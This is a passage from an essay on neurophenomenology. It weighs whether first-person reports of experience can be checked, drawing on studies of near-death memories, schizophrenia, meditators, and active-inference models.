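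Their criticism is a fair comment on Varela's ambitions, but an experiment could hardly answer it. Suppose patients learn to stop seizures by concentrating on a mental task. Froese and Sykes could say that the experience of concentrating affected the brain. Someone who thinks experience is a brain process would say that one brain process affected another, and someone who thinks experience has no effects would say that the brain activity accompanying the experience stopped the seizures. All three would predict the same recordings. The dispute over privacy does not depend on settling this, since people can check a description of an experience without knowing whether the experience caused anything.

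The studies that Froese and Sykes review are more useful as evidence about whether first-person descriptions can be checked. In 2019 Charlotte Martial and colleagues recorded the brain activity of five people while they relived a near-death experience and another happy memory, both in ordinary consciousness and under hypnosis. When they relived the near-death experience, they had more alpha activity, a slower rhythm, at the front and back of the head. This suggests that the memory differs from other happy memories, but it is little evidence of whether the memory is accurate.

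In 2020 Barnaby Nelson and colleagues started from an existing psychiatric description of schizophrenia as a disturbance of the basic sense of being the subject of one's own experience. They tested healthy people, people at very high risk of psychosis and people having a first episode. As they had predicted, those who had trouble telling the sources of their experiences apart also tended to report a disturbed sense of self. They had also predicted a link between a disturbed sense of self and "aberrant salience", in which unimportant things seem significant, but they found none. They suggested that aberrant salience may instead involve a disturbed experience of the world.

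The failed prediction is encouraging because it shows that data can lead researchers to revise a theory about experience. But it falls short of what Varela needed, because researchers revised only their view of which disturbances go together. No patient had to withdraw a description of what the disturbance was like.

### Meditators and computational models

Much recent research relies on experienced meditators, who have practised observing their experience for far longer than the subjects in Paris. In *Neurophenomenological Approaches to Meditation and Consciousness Research*, Lutz and colleagues describe studies in which meditators' detailed reports guided the search for behavioural and neural signs of pain regulation, acceptance of mortality, and "self-dissolution", in which the usual sense of being a separate self fades. Such reports may contain distinctions that untrained people would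 miss, which is what critics like Bayne should want to see. To show that the distinctions matter, researchers would still need to compare the detailed reports with simpler ones.

Lutz and colleagues (2024) also discuss deep computational neurophenomenology, which adds mathematical models to the descriptions and brain recordings. The models use active inference, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions. In a simple version, a brain whose estimate of something is m receives a signal s and forms the new estimate

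m′ = m + w(s − m), where w = p_s / (p_s + p_m).

Here p_s is how reliable the brain takes the signal to be, and p_m is how reliable it takes its earlier estimate to be. The more it trusts the signal, the further its estimate moves towards the signal. A model with "parametric depth" also estimates quantities like p_s and p_m, so it represents something about how it works. When a meditator notices that her attention has left her breath, a modeller might describe her as revising how much weight to give the signals from her breathing.

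Turning descriptions into equations could sharpen mutual constraints, because the equations predict particular reaction times or brain rhythms, and those predictions can fail. Varela's 1996 example of the felt present had offered only a resemblance. A failed prediction might result from an error in the description or in the equations. Different equations could also represent the same description, so researchers would need to try several before concluding that the meditator's description was wrong. Even a successful model would not satisfy Froese and Sykes, because the calculations are the same whether or not the brain that carries them out has any experience.

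Models do not solve the problem of agreement between observers either. Meditators from one tradition may describe the loss of self alike because they have discovered the same thing, or because their teachers told them what to expect, as may have happened with Titchener's students at Cornell. The philosopher Christian Coseru agrees with another commentator on Lutz's research that it remains a challenge to develop reporting protocols that make results reproducible. A good test would use meditators from two traditions that teach different things about the self, and interviewers who did not know each person's tradition. If analysts who also did not know this found the same specific structure in both groups' transcripts, shared teaching would be a much less plausible explanation.
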